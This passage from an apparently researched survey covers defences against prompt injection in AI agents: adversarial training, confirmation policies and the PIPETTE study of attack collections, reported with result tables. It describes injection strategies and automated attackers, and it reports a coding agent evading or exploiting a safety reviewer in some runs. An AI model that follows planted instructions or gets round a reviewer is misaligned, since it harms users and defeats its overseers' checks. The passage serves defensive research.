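| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |

Small differences in this table may mean little. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two are the same underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Their results still differ by 0.2 points, which is a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

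All four rates are well below Astra's 8.5%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. Results for finished models also cannot show how much of their robustness comes from adversarial training.

Google DeepMind described its method earlier, in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) and the longer paper it introduced, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers the Gemini 2.5 models. According to SecurityWeek, Google attacks its own model and, when an attack succeeds, fine-tunes the model to ignore that attack and similar ones. This resembles step 4 of the Atlas loop.

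The Google researchers compared this training with a defence that takes much less work, a warning in the prompt that tells the model not to reveal private information after reading untrusted material. The warning had been one of the most effective add-on defences for Gemini 2.0. Training and the warning together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and Google recommends adding training to other defences rather than replacing them with it.

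For its office products, Google routinely generates many variants of each new attack and divides them into a training set and a validation set. It retrains its detectors on the first and checks them on the second. It also uses the variants to improve the instructions for language models that act as defences, and separately trains Gemini itself to be more resistant. This process should catch reworded versions of a known attack quickly. The validation results are less informative about new kinds of attack, because both sets contain variants of the same attacks.

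### Training combined with other safeguards

None of these companies relies on training alone. OpenAI uses the Atlas attacker's successes to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards around the model. Some attacks expose weaknesses that are easier to fix in these safeguards than in the model's weights.

Many of the added defences work on the agent's input. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google uses classifiers to look for malicious instructions in the content Gemini reads. Google also adds markers to untrusted text, such as an email, to help the model avoid following any instructions in it. If such a defence removes or neutralises only the planted instructions, the agent can still finish the user's task.

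Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has something closer to an output filter. A second model reviews certain commands before they run. If it judges a command unsafe, it blocks it and explains why, so the agent can look for a safer approach. In a test at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the reviewer in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra did neither. When a policy is capable enough to work around a filter, the filter's effectiveness therefore depends partly on whether the policy tries to do so.

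OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The next table shows how often, in percent, agents caused unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces with and without this policy. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions made the tasks difficult, so the test is broader than prompt injection.

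| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The policy prevented more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's, and it did not measurably reduce Astra's data leaks. As in the worked comparison, two defences may miss the same failures. The policy is also an instruction the model has to follow, so an attack that takes control of the agent might override it.

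OpenAI also monitors all the work that Astra does with tools for customers, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour. This monitoring does not depend on Astra's cooperation, and OpenAI says it takes significant compute.

Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show that added safeguards can fall far short against a persistent attacker. In one setting VentureBeat describes, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have reached 86% after ten attempts. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to break than others, which a single-attempt success rate doesn't show.

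### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In its December 2025 account of Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. The company says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning earlier that month and advised organisations to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

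Results since then have led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers. In Anthropic's own tests of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers do not choose at random, and attacks still succeeded 2.0% of the time in Gray Swan's more general test.

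A low failure rate also offers less protection against an attacker who can easily try many targets. Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red was 0.21%. At that rate, a malicious email read by 100,000 agents would let the attacker hijack 210 of them.

OpenAI assumes that some attacks on Atlas will get through, so it advises users to stay logged out of accounts when the task allows it, check purchases and emails carefully before approving them, and give the agent narrow instructions. If the agent has no access to a user's bank account, a malicious web page cannot get it to transfer money from that account.

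## Two collections of attacks and the agents trained on them

A developer who trains an agent against an automated attacker, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, has to choose which attacks to train on. An attacker that succeeds more often supplies more examples, but training on them may not produce the safer agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two automated attackers on the same small language model and trained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successes. When the copies were trained with reinforcement learning, the one with more attacks to learn from was easier to hijack.

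### Two attackers, one model

The attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Each trained for 250 steps on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a simulated environment with shopping, software and everyday tasks. A task pair combines a user's task with a planted task that the injection is meant to make the agent carry out. Every successful injection went into that attacker's collection.

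Against Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the task pairs at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The two did almost equally well against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the pairs and produced 1,783 attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and produced 1,671.

He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised imitation, the agent reads the attacked input and learns to copy what the original model did on the same task without an attack. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the attacked task itself and earns the reward

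r = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it completes the planted task. Each is 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 1 only if the agent completes the user's task and not the planted one. On tasks without an attack, the reward is U. As in ARLAS, the agent gains nothing by refusing everything.

The tests used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, whose tasks differ from those in AgentDyn, and three attacks that were absent from training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating chat messages. In the other two attacks, which are adaptive, a language model rewrites an injection up to about 250 times, using the agent's earlier responses. TAP builds a tree of rewrites and drops the weak branches, while the other adaptive attack, a genetic search, keeps varying earlier candidates. The result reported for each agent is the highest success rate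 among the three attacks.

After reinforcement learning, this worst result for Qwen3-4B was 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks hijacked) with PISmith's collection and 27.5% (11 of 40) with RL-Hammer's. For Llama, the counts were 11 with PISmith's collection and 10 with RL-Hammer's. After imitation, PISmith's collection gave the worse result on Llama, with 8 tasks hijacked against 6, but the better one on Qwen3-4B, with 5 against 6. PISmith's collection therefore did worse in three of the four settings.

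### What 40 tasks can show

The result in three out of four settings is less consistent than it sounds. In three of the settings, results for the two collections differ by only one or two tasks. The Llama collections are also nearly the same size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of having more attacks. The sizes differ substantially only on Qwen3-4B, where reinforcement learning and imitation give opposite results. The evidence against the larger collection is mainly the difference between 19 tasks and 11, which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also describes as a small test.

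A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how far chance could have moved these figures. The textbook formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations. One of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 40, the interval is 33% to 63% for the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 16% to 43% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Combining the two intervals gives an interval of about −1 to +39 percentage points for the difference.

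The result is compatible with both no difference and a very large one, but less compatible with the larger collection having helped. A simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives a 97% chance that the agent trained on PISmith's attacks is more vulnerable than the other.

Both agents faced the same 40 task pairs, so comparing them task by task could give a clearer answer than the published totals, which don't show how many tasks were hijacked in both agents. If the 11 tasks hijacked in one agent were all among the 19 hijacked in the other, the agents would differ on eight tasks, all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce such a one-sided split less than 1% of the time. If the 11 and the 19 had no tasks in common, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

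The intervals are also too optimistic because many of the 40 pairs share a planted task. There are only 17 different planted tasks, and all ten pairs set in the Slack messaging service use the same one. An agent that resists a planted task once will probably resist it again, so the 40 pairs provide less information than 40 unrelated tasks would. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations show that intervals are too narrow when they ignore such clusters.

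The intervals also leave out random variation between training runs. *PIPETTE* gives one result for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs. That spread can be large. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), which studies attacks that split a text into unusual tokens, three runs of one defence ended with attack success rates ranging from 1% to 8%. Results varied more between these runs than between training objectives.

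He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs because static attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages are far higher than a random sample of tasks would give. This does not obviously favour either collection, since both agents faced the same pairs. The Llama results are harder to interpret, because the researchers had not chosen the pairs for Llama's weaknesses. Even without a defence, Llama was hijacked on only 7.5% of the pairs by TAP and 17.5% by the genetic search. After reinforcement learning, its worst results were 25.0% and 27.5%, which may be little or no improvement, depending on how well ChatInject worked on these pairs before training.

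### Many rewordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues suggest that PISmith's extra successes came from applying the same few strategies to more tasks. For example, an attacker might discover that it can divert the agent by claiming the user's task is already finished, and then keep reusing that claim. An agent trained on thousands of versions of this claim may learn to ignore it but still fall for a different strategy.

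Both attackers include measures to prevent such repetition, but these measures respond to wording. PISmith receives a bonus for varied word choice, and the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer tried rewarding differences between whole texts, but the attacker could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

To check the explanation, He and colleagues needed a measure of strategies that ignores wording. They built it in four steps:

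1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out names, account numbers and other details of the task.
2. A second model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate all the explanations.
4. For a new attack, the program finds the closest combination of known strategies, and a language model rates how fully they explain the attack. The rating becomes a score from 0 (an unknown strategy) to 1 (fully explained).

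Step 3 is sparse dictionary learning, which minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the explanation vectors, D contains the strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term is the approximation error. The second penalises explanations that combine many strategies, and α sets the penalty's strength.

The researchers rebuilt the list of strategies every 25 training steps, using all the attacks found so far, and scored it on ChatInject's attacks. The score should rise if an attacker keeps finding useful new strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped rising, or slowly fell, after the first two rebuilds. The attacker in PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, later reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

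These scores fit the explanation, but the measure is rough. A collection cannot lose strategies as it grows, so PISmith's falling score must come partly from how the algorithm fits the list. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rare ones. The rating scale is also uneven, because an attack that the known strategies half explain rates only 2 out of 5. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgements, and ChatInject is only one kind of attack.

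### Other evidence on variety

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) also reports this narrowing, in an attacker trained to get harmful answers from a chat model and rewarded only for success. After 24 updates, eight attacks on the same request were 0.61 to 0.63 times as far apart in meaning as the untrained attacker's, across all three runs. The attacker's success rate against a fixed copy of the chat model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

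In two of the runs, attack variety rose well above its starting level before falling, so a check early in training would have missed the problem. The defender was also learning throughout. In Self-RedTeam, a learning defender was associated with more varied attacks, but here the attacks still narrowed. Tava did not test whether the narrower attacks produced a weaker defender.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* tested two methods of encouraging varied word choice after its attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. Encouraging varied word choice therefore seems to be the wrong remedy, and the paper concludes that the attacker probably needs a reward defined in terms of strategies.

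*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave the same chat model the same defence training on two sets of attacks. One set came from PAIR, the adaptive program that also attacked Self-RedTeam's models. The other came from an attacker that had learned by trial and error without any examples of jailbreaks. Across five kinds of attack, training on the second set reduced a score for harmful answers by an average of 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for the PAIR set. The PAIR-trained model improved most against PAIR, which was one of the five.

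This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters, though the experiment compares two sources of attacks rather than two measured levels of variety. The better-defended model also became less useful. Its score on a conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, and it answered 44.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless requests. It refused most of the requests involving fiction or games, probably because the attacks used to train it relied heavily on fictional settings.

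The retokenization study separates the effect of variety from that of number more directly, by keeping the number of distinct training samples constant while reducing the number of different prompts they came from. With fewer prompts, a small Llama model resisted unseen attacks less well, and with very few it also lost more of its general ability. The attacks are unlike prompt injections, but the finding matches the explanation for PISmith's result.

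### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker uses the strategy score during training as well as afterwards. Its training goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes six injections for each of 12 task pairs and tries them on a frozen copy of the original agent.
2. Each successful injection earns the usual reward, plus a bonus if the known strategies do not explain it.
3. The program saves every successful injection for training the agent.
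4. After every 25 steps, the program rebuilds its list of strategies. It keeps the old records and adds attacks that scored below 0.5.

The bonus is

A × (1 − C)

where A is 1 if the attack works and C is the strategy score. If two attacks succeed, and their scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the familiar one earns a bonus of 0.1 and the new one 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus however original it is, so the attacker cannot profit from writing nonsense. Rebuilding the list removes the bonus for a new strategy once the attacker has used it for a while. Keeping the old records stops the attacker from earning the bonus again by returning to an earlier strategy.

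The next table compares all three collections. The attack columns give the worst result across the three unseen attacks on the 40 task pairs. The clean columns give the share of 97 AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed with no attack. All figures are percentages.

| Collection and training | Qwen3-4B, attack | Qwen3-4B, clean | Llama, attack | Llama, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 61.86 | – | 40.21 |
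| RL-Hammer, imitation | 15.0 | 49.48 | 15.0 | 15.46 |
| RL-Hammer, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 54.64 | 25.0 | 29.90 |
| PISmith, imitation | 12.5 | 53.61 | 20.0 | 16.49 |
| PISmith, reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 60.82 | 27.5 | 25.77 |
| PIPETTE, imitation | 2.5 | 58.76 | 5.0 | 29.90 |
| PIPETTE, reinforcement learning | 20.0 | 59.79 | 10.0 | 35.05 |

Training on PIPETTE's collection gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings, while the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer was less consistent. But PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so the number and variety of attacks increased together. PIPETTE's attacker also worked on 12 task pairs per step, compared with four for the other attackers, so each pair came up about five times during training instead of about twice. Some of the benefit may come from covering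 more tasks rather than more strategies.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

In all six comparisons in the table, imitation gave a lower attack success rate than reinforcement learning but preserved less clean performance. On RL-Hammer's attacks, for instance, imitation reduced the number of clean tasks Llama completed from 39 of 97 to 15, while reinforcement learning reduced it to 29.

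He and colleagues offer a likely reason. An agent trained by imitation sees one correct sequence of actions but gets no feedback when it departs from that sequence. It may learn to stop whenever it reads something that looks like an instruction, even if the text is harmless. Reinforcement learning scores the agent's own attempts, so an agent that stops early loses the reward. Some of the apparent robustness of imitation-trained agents may therefore come from giving up before they reach the planted task.

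After imitation training on PIPETTE's collection, Qwen3-4B still completed 57 clean tasks, only three fewer than the original model, and the strongest attack succeeded on one task in 40. With Llama, imitation training reduced the number of clean tasks completed by 10, and reinforcement learning reduced it by 5 to 14, depending on the collection.

The reward may explain part of this loss. An agent that ignores the planted instructions but stops before finishing the user's task earns 0, the same as an agent that follows the planted instructions. The training algorithm also learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from the reward when every attempt earns 0. This may happen often with a model that completes only 40% of clean tasks.

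### Credit for each word

PIPETTE replaces both kinds of training with a third, which teaches the agent to check its actions and tells it which words in an attempt were good or bad:

1. The original model writes 384 example runs that include two checks, and the agent learns from them. Before acting, it asks whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's task. The material may supply information for that task but cannot authorise a new one.
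2. The agent then practises by reinforcement learning for 200 steps. A quarter of the tasks contain no attack. It earns the defence reward above and a smaller one for carrying out the checks.
3. On attacked tasks, the program also gives credit to each token in the agent's reasoning and actions.

For step 3, the program computes how likely the agent would have been to write the same token under two sets of hidden guidance. One tells it to ignore the planted instructions, and the other tells it to follow them. The credit for token y is

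log [p(y | ignore) / p(y | follow)]

Suppose the token that begins a payment has a probability of 0.1 under the first guidance and 0.6 under the second. Its credit is log(1/6), or about −1.8, so training makes that token less likely. A token that continues the user's task gets positive credit, even if the attempt fails. The program subtracts the average credit, limits extreme values and adds a tenth of the result to the score for the whole attempt. The guidance is available only in training, where the developer knows which text the attacker planted.

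He and colleagues added these parts one at a time for Qwen3-4B, using PIPETTE's collection throughout. The table gives percentages, and the results under attack come from 420 task pairs attacked with ChatInject.

| Training | Planted task done | User's task done, attacked | User's task done, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19 | 31.90 | 61.86 |
| Defence reward only | 3.57 | 45.48 | 59.79 |
| With the two checks | 2.38 | 56.90 | 60.82 |
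| With checks and credit for each token | 1.43 | 58.10 | 64.95 |

The defence reward accounts for nearly all of the fall in successful attacks, and the checks account for much of the rise in tasks completed under attack. With credit assigned to each token, the agent completed four more of the 97 clean tasks. The researchers hoped for an increase, but one this small could be due to chance.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its method also gives credit to each token, based on how likely the original model would have been to write it without the injection. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for each answer cut the model's completion of AgentDojo tasks from 92.8% to 82.5%, while SecOPD lowered it only to 90.7%. Peng and colleagues also trained a new PISmith attacker against each finished model. Given ten attempts,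 these attackers succeeded on 9.0% of examples against SecOPD and 61.2% against the single-reward model. However, the single-reward model did better against a static AgentDojo attack, which succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% against SecOPD.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of assigning credit to each token. The single reward depended only on whether the model followed the injection and, unlike PIPETTE's, gave no credit for completing the user's task. In their own tests, He and colleagues found that SecOPD completed 84.54% of clean AgentDojo tasks, compared with 93.81% for the original model. Its effect on ordinary performance seems to depend on the test setup.

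### Results under adaptive attack

He and colleagues tested the complete system on three models with the two adaptive attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the 40 chosen task pairs and the percentage of clean tasks completed. Gpt-oss-20b is an open model that OpenAI had already trained to prioritize a user's instructions over those in other text.

| Model and defence | TAP | Genetic search | Clean tasks completed |
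|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 7.5 | 17.5 | 40.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 29.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 41.24 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0 | 70.0 | 93.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 84.54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 92.78 |
| Gpt-oss-20b, as released | 50.0 | 92.5 | 50.52 |
| Gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 49.48 |

PIPETTE had the lowest rate on every model, between 0% and 10%. On the two larger models, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The exact rates are less certain. By the Wilson formula, zero successes in 40 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to 9%, and four successes with a rate of 4% to 23%.

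Clean performance hardly changed. Each of the three models completed one more or one fewer task than before. Qwen3-4B went from 60 tasks to 63 (61.86% to 64.95%), which is not clear evidence of improvement but makes a large loss unlikely. The adaptive tests of the complete system did not include Qwen3-4B, so the 0–10% range does not cover it.

When under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task less often after training. Its completion rate on the 40 pairs fell from 97.5% to 87.5% under TAP and 90.0% under the genetic search. The 97.5% includes runs in which the agent also completed the planted task, so it overstates how well the untrained agent served its users.

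Both adaptive attacks used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the injections, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and defence. They did not train a new attacker against the finished agents, whereas Peng and colleagues did so with SecOPD and researchers did so with the defended Go programs. A stronger attacker, or one that exploited a weakness found only in the trained agent, could produce higher rates.

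### Filters and trained agents on the same tasks

He and colleagues also compared PIPETTE with defences that leave the agent's weights unchanged. PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors that discard flagged material before the agent reads it. MELON and CaMeL are closer to output filters, because they control what the agent may do. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden, to catch actions that come from the material alone. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request, and another, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted text. The simplest defence in the table repeats the user's task after the material.

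The attacked columns are averages over five static attacks, each on 420 AgentDojo task pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, planted task done | Qwen3-4B, user's task done | Qwen3-4B, clean | Llama, planted task done | Llama, user's task done | Llama, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29 | 44.48 | 61.86 | 13.48 | 33.05 | 40.21 |
| Repeating the task | 17.10 | 49.14 | 60.82 | 6.57 | 34.57 | 36.08 |
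| PromptGuard | 10.29 | 25.52 | 63.92 | 4.57 | 18.14 | 31.96 |
| PIGuard | 3.33 | 33.76 | 63.92 | 2.48 | 29.52 | 35.05 |
| MELON | 3.86 | 37.67 | 54.64 | 4.52 | 28.38 | 32.99 |
| CaMeL | 1.71 | 37.05 | 57.73 | 1.33 | 27.95 | 41.24 |
| PIPETTE | 0.48 | 57.86 | 64.95 | 0.43 | 39.05 | 41.24 |

The detectors did not visibly reduce Qwen3-4B's performance without attacks, but under attack the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks with them than with no defence. When a detector discards an email because it contains a planted instruction, it also discards the information the agent needed. The trained agent could read the email, ignore the instruction and continue with the task.

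A run can count in both attacked columns, because an agent sometimes completes both the user's task and the planted one. The share of runs in which the agent completed only the user's task is therefore at most the user's-task figure and at least that figure minus the planted-task figure. On Qwen3-4B, this share is between 57.4% and 57.9% for PIPETTE and between 32.0% and 49.1% for repeating the task, the best of the alternatives on this measure. PIPETTE therefore leads regardless of how often the agents completed both tasks.

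ChatInject attacks succeeded less often against PromptGuard and CaMeL than against PIPETTE. On Qwen3-4B, 0.24% of those attacks succeeded against PromptGuard and 1.43% against PIPETTE, but the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 58.10% with PIPETTE. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, PIPETTE again had the lowest average attack success rate on both models, at 0.70% and 0.50%. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more tasks there when the user's task was repeated than it did with PIPETTE, but more attacks succeeded.

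All these attacks were static, so the ranking could change under adaptive attacks. PIPETTE also had a small advantage because its agents had learned the two checks partly on AgentDojo's weaker attacks, which the researchers left out of the tests. They did not test a PIPETTE agent behind any of the filters, so the results don't show whether PIPETTE and the filters would miss the same attacks.

PIPETTE needs extra computation mainly in training, which involved about 18,000 attempted attacks and then about 14,400 practice runs for each agent. In use, the checks made Qwen3-4B between 0.5 seconds faster and 0.6 seconds slower per task on average, depending on the type of task. MELON took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as PIPETTE because it runs the agent twice. PromptGuard and PIGuard added at most about 1.5 seconds per task.
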